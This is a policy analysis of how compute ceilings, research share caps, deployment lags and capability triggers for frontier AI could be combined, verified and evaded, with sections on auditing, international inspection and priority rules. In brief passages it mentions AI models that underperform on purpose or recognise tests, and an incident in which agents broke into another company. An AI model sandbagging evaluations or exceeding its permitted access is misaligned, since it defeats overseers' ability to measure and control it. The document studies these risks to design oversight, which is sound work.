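Under the system that Dean and Larsen propose, a single false record could defeat both a research share cap and a deployment lag. A company would log each job on its chips, with the number of chip-hours and who ran it. For jobs that run a finished model, the log would also name the model. An auditor could use the chip-hours to check the cap, and the same records to check that researchers were obeying the lag. If the company recorded a research agent's work as service to an outside customer, the work would not count towards the research share,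 and the company would appear to be using its newest model legally.

The company would first classify its own jobs, using both AI and human judgement, and the auditor would then check the results. Dean and Larsen warn that executives might lie, or that employees might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. The figures could also drift without deliberate deception, because staff have a reason to prefer labels that leave more room for research. If one auditor verifies both limits, a company that misleads it about one may also mislead it about the other.

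Legal liability could make false records less likely. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, and later moving the figures into financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with real penalties. They expect chief executives and boards would then review the figures much more carefully. This would strengthen both checks without making them independent of each other.

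The two limits would be more independent if the capability trigger used evidence from outside the company. Anyone can test a publicly released model without seeing the company's logs, so a trigger based on such tests could work even if the compute accounts were false. This doesn't help with models that the company uses only internally, which may matter most for automated research. A trigger based on the observed speed-up of research would be even less independent, because the company holds nearly all the data.

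Methods for detecting deliberate underperformance differ in whether they rely on the company's own records. Training a model further on research tasks can reveal hidden abilities and requires only the model. Searching through the company's research requires those records, which may be the same ones that auditors use to check the compute cap.

### Progress through whatever the limit leaves free

A company can obey a limit and still put its effort into whatever the limit doesn't cover. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) estimates how much progress might continue under a limit on pretraining loss like the one Pachocki proposed.

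The analysis covers 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from a simple formula:

score = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

The base model is the model after pretraining and before any later training. Ivanov adjusted its perplexity for differences in how companies split text into tokens. The number c then measures how much scores rise per year among models that predict text equally well.

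Capability at fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is 52% of the second (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held under a legal limit, capping perplexity would at most about halve the speed of progress. Improvements that now take a year would take about 23 months, or between 16 and 34 months across the interval.

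The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other material. This partly answers the criticism that OpenAI's loss figures, measured on its own code, might reflect a growing emphasis on code in training. Restricting the analysis to a single company's models changed the estimate more, but the margins of error still included 52%.

Ivanov says it is far from certain that the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a cap made later training and longer reasoning the only ways to improve. The 19 models came out when companies were free to improve pretraining too. Under a cap, companies would have more money and researchers for the later stages, which could push progress above 52% of its old pace. But gains from the later stages might also become harder to find if the base models stopped improving. The estimate shows how much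 room companies would have to shift their effort, but not how they would respond to an actual limit.

Companies might also cheat. Kaplan had objected that they could easily make their loss look worse, and Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be arbitrarily capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, because it assigns that text zero probability. An auditor would readily spot this trick, but subtler ones might work.

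These results suggest choosing a second limit that covers what the first does not. If a loss limit is already in place, a FLOP ceiling on pretraining would add little, because both leave reinforcement learning unrestricted. A research share cap would cover reinforcement learning, which runs on research chips, but would still let models reason for longer when serving customers. A trigger based on the finished model's abilities could cover both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

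### Compute caps compared with deployment lags

Combining the two limits could also be worthwhile apart from making evasion harder, if they slow research in different ways. Lifland and Romeo Dean compared research share caps with deployment lags and capability freezes in a November 2026 post under their forum names, elifland and romeo. They judged the cap to be about as good as a lag or freeze, or slightly better, but said they might well change their minds. If politics were no obstacle, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag or freeze has lasting, structural benefits. They consider the options close enough that people should push for one if it is much more feasible.

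A cap takes chips away from experiments on the first day, but its effect fades as the company buys more chips. A lag withholds the newest models from research, so it has little effect while AI contributes little and more as AI does more of the work. Buying more chips wouldn't shorten the lag. Under Greenblatt's formula, if withholding those models halved a company's effective research labour, its research pace would fall to about 68% of what it would otherwise be. If it cut that labour to a tenth, the pace would fall to about 28%.

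Which rule slows research more depends partly on what has been speeding it up. METR's finding that most of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI would be a reason to restrict the models that researchers use. Tadepalli attributes more of the acceleration to extra chips and sees this as a reason to restrict research compute. A regulator that can't settle the dispute could hedge by using both rules.

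In August, Lifland and colleagues advised against combining a lag with their full set of compute minimums. The November post may not conflict with that advice, since it favours the combination only when ignoring political feasibility. It also compares the policies mainly by how well they slow AI development, so it isn't evidence that two limits would be harder to evade than one. A company that hid chips or falsified its logs could evade both.

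The post distinguishes an internal lag, which delays only the company's own use of a model, from a uniform lag, which also delays its release to the public. Under an internal lag, the company's researchers could still use the model through an outside account, or use a rival's newest public model. A uniform lag on every company would prevent both, but the public would have to wait too.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would rather block internal use of risky models than move compute away from research. He doesn't oppose compute rules in general, and he inspired the August plan's minimum for published safety research. According to elifland and romeo, he makes the case mostly for a regime based on risk assessments, whereas they compare the policies in isolation.

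Under capability-triggered obligations, an assessor judges how dangerous a particular model is. If the model might sabotage the company's research, barring it from that research addresses the danger directly, whereas a compute cap would only reduce how much of the research it does. This is a good argument for restricting internal use when assessors can identify the risky models. The argument is weaker when they can't, because a cap also slows the development of models whose dangers nobody has recognised. Lifland's point about hidden chips still applies, since someone must check that no internal job is running a blocked model.

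*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more detailed version. Before using a new version of a model for anything except safety testing, a company would file that version's hash with an auditor and wait a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, so the company can't file one version and later claim it filed another.

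The waiting period would apply only to model families that are substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait and also exceed a minimum level. The proposal is therefore a small capability trigger followed by a delay. Training could continue during the wait, partly because blocking it would give developers a reason to save fewer versions for testing, and partly to avoid a buildup of unused methods. A hash can't show that the company has filed every model or that no unfiled model is running, so this proposal also depends on compute records.

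### How much a second limit adds when companies obey

Gan's model of how a company divides its chips gives a reason to doubt that restricting capabilities research adds much to a requirement to do more safety work. The model starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends, 18 months later at full speed, when AI outperforms top experts. The company begins with 50% of its chips on capabilities research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. At any moment the danger of losing control of AI is

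danger = (risk from time + risk from progress × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Risk from time builds up every month that a capable model is in use. Risk from progress comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Slowing down gives safety researchers longer to build up S before stronger models arrive, but it also means more months of exposure to each model along the way.

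The regulator caps customers' losses at 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. Moving customers' chips to safety research within that limit lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by only another 0.91 percentage points. If the chance starts at 25%, moving customers' chips to safety research lowers it to 14%, again within one percentage point of the best rule.

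Cutting capabilities research adds so little partly because it causes only a modest delay. In the model, the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, and the company's total compute doubles every six months. Halving the research share therefore delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months. The delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research no longer needs when the period ends. At the allocation Gan examines, a unit of safety compute taken from capabilities research reduces danger by 25% more than one taken from customers, but customers lose about 68% more in services.

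Taking chips from capabilities research becomes the cheaper way to fund safety if customers can't use the chips the company frees, or if the company starts with more than about 64% of its compute in research, even when customers could use all the freed chips. Gan notes that in Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. For that company, cutting capabilities research is the cheaper option in the model, so the small gain in the baseline isn't a good guide.

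Slowing down can still reduce risk in Gan's model. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The rules Gan reports for the main cases cause at most 5.5 months of delay, because they reach the limit on lost services first. A government willing to impose larger losses on customers could delay longer, and Gan finds that raising the limit makes cutting capabilities research more attractive.

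The most important assumption about evasion is that the regulator can see how the company uses its compute and enforce the allocation. The model has only one company, which has no goals of its own, and it represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on delay. So nobody in it hides chips, mislabels research or makes an AI system underperform.

A company required to use more chips for safety research might use some of them for capabilities research and label it as safety. A cap on research's share of compute wouldn't stop this if it relied on the same labels, but an outside test of the resulting models might. Gan's estimate of less than one percentage point applies to a company that follows the rules and to a second limit that is also on compute. It doesn't measure how much a capability trigger would add by exposing a company that had lied about its compute.

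## Whether two limits cost more to verify

Gan assumes a regulator that can see how a company uses all its chips at no cost, but a real regulator would have to pay inspectors, get them access and deal with their mistakes. The more evidence inspectors can use to check both limits, the less the second limit adds to the cost.

### What an inspector has to see

The table assumes that the trigger sets off a halt or a deployment lag, so someone has to check that the developer obeys it.

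| Evidence | Compute ceiling | Capability trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number and location of chips | yes | yes, to check a halt |
| Chip-hours used by each job | yes | yes, to check a halt |
| Purpose of each job | yes for a research share cap; a cap on training runs only requires telling training from other work | yes, to check a halt or a lag |
| Models the company has and uses internally | no | yes |
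| Results of demanding tests on those models | no | yes |
| Research logs and records of progress | only to check how the company labelled its jobs | yes, if the trigger is a research speed-up |
| Interviews with staff | helpful for finding hidden chips and false labels | helpful for finding untested models |

A regulator needs to know about chips, chip-hours and the purpose of jobs to verify either limit. Only the trigger also requires checking models, tests and most of the research logs. The cost of adding a second limit therefore depends on which one the regulator starts with. A regulator that enforces a trigger already has to track chips, so it could add a compute cap with little more than another calculation on the same records. To add a trigger, a regulator that only counts chips would need access to unreleased models and a second staff who can test them.

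Testing is expensive partly because a model's score depends on how hard the tester tries. A small model that reasons at length can beat a model fourteen times its size that runs at standard settings. A tester who uses too little computing power could therefore miss an ability that the company uses every day.

The main argument that the costs overlap is Lifland's point that undetected computing power would defeat nearly any slowdown. His best guess, with medium confidence, is that nearly all rules for slowing AI need an inventory of chips and an account of their use. He thinks capability measurements would help with all of these rules but are necessary for only some. Dean and Larsen reach the same view with a different argument. They say a rule that slows AI development must either cut an input, such as computing power or labour, or require a safeguard that makes the inputs less productive.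 A company could ignore either kind of rule on chips it had misreported.

Measuring the trigger can require compute records. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff examined data on training compute, headcount, benchmark results and the use of AI to estimate the speed-up at Anthropic. Without the compute figures, they would have struggled to separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips.

### Compute disclosure, step by step

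Dean and Larsen describe the shared part of the work in most detail. Their scheme, verified compute allocation disclosure, has four steps.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, with the chip type, the time and the chip-hours. A research job's entry points to its code and datasets, to the agent that started it and to any jobs it started in turn. An entry for serving a customer includes the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the exchange later feeds into training. It also includes a transcript, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one.
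2. **Classification.** The company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It also estimates how much capacity sits idle as spares, during breakdowns or in racks not yet in use.
3. **Publication.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the breakdown, its methods, its conversion ratios and an estimated error rate. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that it labelled as non-capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used.
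4. **Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the published figures, and the disclosure lists any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.

In the illustrative breakdown, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute. A second version shows the same company after it has reallocated its chips. Capabilities research falls to 19% and serving customers rises to 51%. Misuse filters and other research get 11% each, and 7% is still idle.

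An inaccurate conversion ratio between chips could hide a lot of research. Suppose a company uses 100,000 hours on a new chip for research and 300,000 hours on H100s for customers, and the new chip does the work of three H100s. Research then takes half of the company's compute. If the company counts the new chip as only two H100s, research appears to take 40%.

The random sample gives outsiders a modest check on the labels. If disguised capabilities work used 10% of the compute labelled as other research, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96% chance of including at least one disguised project. If it used 1%, the chance would be 26%. In either case, someone would still have to recognise the disguised project from its description.

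Dean and Larsen admit that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies strong reasons to get around it. They worry most about two loopholes: work that helps the company but runs on chips missing from its logs ("outside compute"), and capabilities work that the company classifies as something else. Either can happen without a deliberate lie, since a team can buy a useful dataset without asking whose chips produced it, and a manager can sincerely believe that a project is about safety. Sampling the company's own projects doesn't detect outside compute. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company uses neither loophole, which would make it harder for executives to claim later that they misunderstood.

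The maximum penalty under California's SB 53, which would cover the first disclosures, is $1 million. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. Nobody has tested that figure on a company that was trying to cheat. A stricter limit also requires more accurate accounting, because the same error is larger relative to the allowance. If the figure means 6% of all the company's compute, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21%, and under Greenblatt's formula its research would go about 16% faster than the regulator intended. Under the August plan by Lifland and colleagues, which leaves only 5% for capabilities research, the same error could let a company use 11%, and its research would go about 43% faster than intended.

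### What counts as capabilities research

Every version of this accounting needs a definition of capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for one. Restricting the compute spent on work that fits the definition should slow AI progress substantially. The restriction should still work when companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the definition. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

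A very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does, would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield exempt some work because companies need compute to improve safety, and because selling access to outsiders spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if these caused too many disputes.

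They would rather count a harmless project as capabilities research than exempt one that improves capabilities. Under a cap, a company loses some of its allowance if an auditor wrongly counts a harmless project. But if the auditor wrongly exempts a project that improves capabilities, the company can move more and more chips into it without breaking the rule. Much of the research this caution restricts would be safety research, because so much of it also helps capabilities.

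Westover and Sheffield treat jobs that use very little compute as negligible. This is reasonable for a compute cap, which can't stop people from having ideas that need little compute anyway, and it means auditors don't have to examine thousands of tiny jobs.

An auditor needs this definition to enforce a deployment lag, though a capability test can be run without it. If the same law has a research share cap, the auditor will already have applied the definition to most of the jobs in the logs.

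### What evaluators can see today

Evaluators inside two leading companies have begun the extra work that the trigger requires. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, although it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

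OpenAI followed in mid-November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

This access has already changed what an outsider could conclude about a threshold. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of 2. It was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. A regulator with a trigger at 2 and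 only the public report would have had little reason to investigate further.

The public still can't check most of METR's evidence. METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same access might have reached a different figure.

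Evaluators with access to a model may still be unable to tell whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Even with extensive non-public data, METR concluded only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could also score below its real research ability, even if evaluators have full access to it.

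The Anthropic speed-up assessment took about 27 staff-weeks, and Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Reading the records that agents leave can cost much more. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and an improvised message board with 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse these records, or about $300 per transcript. It had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. It also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

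That was one incident, whereas a trigger based on research speed-up would need someone to review the work of thousands of agents throughout the year. Sampling would reduce the cost.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and the two organisations are too close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would probably have to decline the audit. A law could fix the access problem by giving evaluators a right to enter, and money could partly fix the staff shortage. The ties are harder to fix, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked with, studied with or befriended the people who build them,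 whereas a chip auditor could come from a much larger profession.

### Checks between governments

Governments would need stronger evidence than a domestic regulator, because a rival state can use its intelligence services to deceive inspectors. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must confirm both that the declared uses of chips are real and comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. The study covers rules on thousands of chips running for months, and draws on 18 interviews with experts.

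The table combines its findings with those of Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Use for the ceiling | Use for the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors and cameras at data centres | usable now, given access | count chips and keep them in place | check that a halt is real |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | usable now, effect uncertain | find hidden chips and false records | find untested models and rigged tests |
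| National intelligence | in use for other treaties | find hidden data centres | find secret projects |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | small changes to existing technology | prevent large training runs | enforce a halt on training |
| Taps on the network between chips | need research; could fit existing chips | check what a job was | check which model ran |
| Power sensors and re-running of jobs | need research | check that the declared jobs account for all the computing | check that the records are genuine |
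| Security features inside chips | basic versions common; strong ones need research | record what each chip did | confirm that the tested model is the one in use |
| Secure environments for testing | basic versions near; probably too weak against a hostile state | none | test a model without exposing it |

Seven of the eight mechanisms could serve both limits because, as Baker and colleagues explain, much of the work is the same whatever the rule. Inspectors have to identify which models, data and code a developer used before they can test them.

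Scher and Thiergart list three difficulties in evaluating another country's model: testing the right model, keeping both sides' secrets safe and using a test that works. Better chips and secure testing environments could solve the first two but not the third. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing is still so young that many important properties may remain impossible to measure. A regime with both limits therefore faces a scientific problem that a plain compute ceiling avoids.

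The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things that inspectors could verify now or in the near future. Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about verifying allocation. Inspectors can already count chips in person, but most of the methods Scher and Thiergart review need years of research, including nearly all those that would show what the chips are doing. They think that giving inspectors access, for example by letting them be present in the data centre, can often replace technology.

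One of the more practical ideas is a version of the slow cables in MIRI's draft agreement. Chips would be kept in groups of, say, 128, with only a slow link from each group to the outside. This could help enforce a ceiling on training without revealing any code. It wouldn't show whether the text passing through the link was a customer's letter or an agent's plan for a new experiment, so it would do little to help enforce a research share cap or a deployment lag.

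*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a design that would use network taps to record the data passing between chips. Analysis would happen later, in rooms with no outside connection or possibly through cryptographic proofs once those are good enough. The design also avoids the need for chips that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart, whose method of re-running jobs would need such chips, call them a tall order. Separating recording from analysis suits a layered regime because inspectors could analyse the same recording twice, once to measure the computing used and again to identify the model.

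None of this technology could verify compliance with an agreement signed tomorrow. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The technical tools would allow operators to switch the data centres back on. A shutdown is easy to verify, and verifying it requires neither a capability test nor a record of each job's purpose. Whether there is one limit or two, most of the cost of verification comes from letting the chips keep running.

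Hidden chips make both limits harder to verify, but a regime has to do the work of tracing chips only once, however many limits it enforces. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's attempt to locate the world's frontier AI chips from public sources, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner but matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and governments with sales records and spies could do better. New chips are easier to track because three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory they need and one makes the most advanced lithography machines.

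### Shared costs and exposed secrets

All this supports the claim that the two limits share most of their verification costs, at least for records and inspections. The claim is weakest for a simple ceiling on the size of training runs, because checking that ceiling doesn't provide most of the information a trigger needs. Adding a trigger could then multiply the cost. It would cost much less to add one to a research share cap, because the auditor would already be reading the logs.

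However, the main obstacle may be secrecy rather than money. A government or company might accept inspectors who count chips but refuse inspectors who test its best unreleased model, because the results would show a rival how far ahead it is. A treaty that required both kinds of inspection might therefore secure neither. The concern is real, since the Anthropic redactions covered evidence about research speed that could have helped competitors.

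But accounting for compute also exposes secrets. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as its example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. The number of chips a company owns is hardly secret, as satellites can see large data centres and investors can read about the spending. The logs that a research share cap requires are another matter. They point to training code and datasets, which a rival would probably value more than a test score. The amount of exposure therefore depends on the version of each limit:

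- a chip count with tests of public models reveals very little;
- a chip count with tests of unreleased models reveals how strong those models are, and here the trigger is the more intrusive limit;
- a research share cap with the same tests reveals most through the cap;
- a trigger based on research speed-up reveals about as much as the cap, because evaluators have to see how the research is done.

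Secure testing environments could reduce the exposure by running only code that both sides have approved and releasing only the result. They might satisfy two companies sooner than two governments, since Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined state. An embedded evaluator, such as METR, is the low-technology alternative. METR sees nearly everything and publishes a conclusion, which works if everyone who relies on the conclusion trusts METR. The US and Chinese governments would have trouble finding an evaluator they both trusted.

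The prediction that rivals would accept one limit but refuse the two together is untested, since no governments have signed an agreement that includes either kind of inspection. It matters more for treaties than for national laws, because a legislature can require a company to open its logs and submit its models, but nobody can require that of China or the United States.

### False alarms and selective testing

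Each additional check is another chance to accuse a developer that has done nothing wrong. Suppose the compute audit and the capability test each give a false alarm 5% of the time, independently. An innocent developer that faces both is accused with probability

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

If the same mistakes trigger both checks, the combined false-alarm rate stays at 5%. Independent checks would each need a false-alarm rate of about 2.5% to keep the combined rate at 5%, and requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would let more real violators escape detection.

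Frequent checks make false alarms much more likely. With four rounds a year, an innocent developer has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm if each round has one check, and a 34% chance if each has two. At the fortnightly pace that Dean and Larsen suggest, the figures are 74% and 93%. In practice the errors would repeat from one fortnight to the next, so the true figures would be lower, but a regulator still could not treat every alarm as proof.

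The value of an accusation also depends on how many developers cheat. Take 1,000 inspections in which 100 developers breach both limits and 900 breach neither. The illustrative detection rates are 60% for the compute audit and 50% for the capability test.

| Who can be accused | Violators caught | Innocent developers accused | Accusations that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone who fails the compute audit | 60 | 45 | 57% |
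| Anyone who fails the capability test | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| Anyone who fails either | 80 | 88 | 48% |
| Only those who fail both | 30 | 2 | 93% |

Acting whenever either check raises an alarm catches the most violators, but more than half of the accusations are false. This is tolerable if an alarm only leads to a closer look, but it would be dangerous if an alarm led straight to sanctions or to a rival's decision to start racing again. Governments have acted on bad technical intelligence before, as with Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Two states could agree in advance to respond to an alarm in steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, until they have traced it to a technical fault or to cheating.

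A compute filter, under which evaluators test only developers above a compute threshold, reduces both the work and the false alarms. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 developers, ten of them above the threshold, and each assessment takes as long as METR's at Anthropic. Testing all 100 every year would occupy about 53 full-time staff, compared with about five for testing only the ten. An innocent developer below the threshold would be accused only if the auditors overcounted its compute and the evaluators then misjudged its models, which would happen 0.25% of the time.

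The savings shrink as methods improve, because the threshold has to fall to cover the same abilities. Koopmanschap and Barten note that enforcement then becomes more expensive, since more developers have enough computing power to break the rules. The filter also misses developers with modest training runs and fast automated research, and those that hide enough chips to look small.

Random tests would cover part of that gap. If the regulator also tested nine of the 90 small developers each year, its evaluators would have nearly twice as much work, and each small developer would have a one in ten chance of being tested that year. A company whose research had more than doubled in speed would probably still go several years without a test.

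## Which limit governs when they disagree

Even when inspections are accurate, the compute ceiling and the capability trigger can give a regulator conflicting answers. Developer C in the earlier example wants to do a training run three times the size of the ceiling, but tests find that AI barely speeds up its research. A law with both limits therefore needs a priority rule to determine the governing limit, which decides what the developer may do when the two conflict.

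### Five disputes and four priority rules

With the same limits as in that example (10^26 FLOP per training run, and a halt pending outside review at a twofold research speed-up), five kinds of dispute seem likely:

1. Split evaluators. A developer plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, under the ceiling. One evaluator puts its research speed-up at 1.7 and another at 2.3.
2. A harmless giant. A developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and argues that the model will be harmless.
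3. Full compliance. A developer has reached the trigger, carried out every duty and won the reviewers' approval. It now asks to exceed the ceiling.
4. An obsolete ceiling. Better methods let developers build dangerous models with a tenth of the permitted FLOP.
5. A failed test. Nobody can run the research test, or the model recognises it and nobody trusts the result.

A legislature could choose among four priority rules:

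- Stricter limit: a developer must obey whichever limit allows less.
- Rebuttable presumption: regulators presume that a run over the ceiling is too dangerous, but the developer may prove otherwise.
- Earned exemption: a developer that has carried out the triggered obligations may exceed the ceiling.
- Fallback ceiling: test results decide, and the ceiling applies only when measurement fails.

| Dispute | Stricter limit | Rebuttable presumption | Earned exemption | Fallback ceiling |
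| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split evaluators | halt, if the higher reading counts | may train, unless the regulator proves that the speed-up is at least 2 | may train after carrying out the duties | may train, if disagreement counts as failure |
| Harmless giant | no run | may train if it proves its case | may train after carrying out duties it does not yet owe | may train if tests of smaller models count |
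| Full compliance | no run | the duties count as evidence | may train | may train if regulators trust the tests |
| Obsolete ceiling | only the trigger still protects | no presumption against dangerous small runs | nobody needs the exemption | little protection if the test fails |
| Failed test | no large runs | no large runs, since the developer cannot prove its case | no large runs, if the duties include the test | no large runs |

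Obeying the stricter limit suits a regulator that would rather lose a useful model than permit a dangerous one. It also suits a leading company that has just finished a very large run, which can lobby for a ceiling slightly below what its rivals need to catch up. But this rule doesn't resolve the split between evaluators, because both readings concern the same limit. Someone still has to decide whether the regulator must show that the speed-up is at least 2 or the developer must show that it is less than 2. Whoever bears that burden needs the whole margin of error to fall on their side of 2. METR's interval for Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the company would have won only if the regulator bore the burden.

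A rebuttable presumption favours developers with plenty of data and good lawyers. When a developer claims that a planned model over the compute cap would be harmless, the evidence has to come from smaller models, because the large one doesn't exist yet. That evidence can miss abilities that appear only at larger scale. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, describes early versions of GPT-3 that scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers as right or wrong, which hides gradual improvement. They may be right, but a regulator may care only whether the model can do the dangerous task. A developer could also abuse the rule by submitting only its favourable results, or so many documents that the regulator misses its deadline. The presumption should therefore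 stand until the regulator decides.

An earned exemption rewards a company for safety work, which the stricter-limit rule doesn't. Companies that can afford the duties gain most, and they have a reason to lobby for easy ones. The duties may also have little to do with the danger of a larger model, since excellent security doesn't make the next model easier to control. If every leading company earned an exemption, the ceiling would restrict only the companies behind them. Developer C has never reached the trigger and so owes no duties. It would be exempt from the ceiling without doing any safety work, unless the law made it carry out the duties anyway.

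With a fallback ceiling, whether a developer benefits from a broken test depends on the size of its run. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP benefits because the run is under the ceiling. If it expects a bad result, it could hire a second evaluator to disagree with the first, or train its model to do badly on the test. A developer planning 3 × 10^26 FLOP wants the test to work because the ceiling would prohibit its run, and a rival might try to discredit the test. Regulators could remove much of the incentive to break the test by using a lower ceiling when measurement fails, say 10^25 FLOP, which would prohibit the smaller run too.

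### Exemptions, revisions and the backstop

An exemption based on tests has the same weakness as an adjustable ceiling, because a bad test can lift the limit. Suppose a test passes a dangerous model 20% of the time. With a fixed ceiling, no dangerous run above it can go ahead legally. If a pass earns an exemption, a fifth of them can. If developers may take three independent tests and submit the best result, the share rises to

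1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%.

A ceiling that allows this kind of exemption depends on the test it was supposed to back up, so it is no longer a hard backstop.

Supporters of exemptions could reply that legislators will abandon a ceiling that nobody can revise. Such a ceiling might block a large model for designing medicines while allowing a dangerous research agent trained with a tenth of the compute. After a few such cases, legislators might find it easier to scrap the ceiling than to defend it. The record so far only weakly supports this prediction. President Biden introduced what the law-journal article calls the first working compute threshold in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on returning to office in 2025. But that threshold only triggered reporting, and Trump revoked many other orders at the same time, so we can infer little from its revocation about whether an outdated number would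 have survived.

The reply supports revising the ceiling more than it supports granting exemptions. A revision changes the ceiling for every developer from a future date, whereas an exemption lets one developer exceed it now. Regulators could base revisions on evidence from the whole industry, let reductions take effect quickly and delay increases. Developers would still lobby for a higher ceiling, but no developer could raise its own limit with one good test result.

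Revising the ceiling does bring back some need for measurement. The law-journal article cites research finding that better methods are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. If a regulator lowered the ceiling at that rate but the true rate were sixfold a year, the ceiling would be nearly six times too high after two years.

### How the EU AI Act mixes the two tests

The EU's AI Act joins a compute count to a judgement about capability, although it uses them to decide which models bring extra duties and not to ban large runs. The duties include evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm), reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. Under the text adopted in June 2024, the legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Compute serves as evidence of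 this, in several steps:

1. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, regulators presume that the model has high-impact capabilities.
2. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.
3. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument inadequate, the duties apply.
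4. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.
5. A provider whose model the Commission has designated may ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and objective reasons.

The Commission bases a designation on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These cover the model's size, training data, training compute, input and output types, benchmark results, autonomy, available tools and reach. The Commission presumes that a model's reach is high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

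The Commission can change the 10^25 figure and add benchmarks as methods and hardware improve. It uses a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The law-journal article similarly recommends treating a compute threshold as a filter that leads to further scrutiny and providing a way to update it.

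The Act's answers to the five disputes come closest to a rebuttable presumption:

- When evaluators disagree about a model below the threshold, the Commission can weigh their results and designate it.
- A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is harmless, but it has to make the case.
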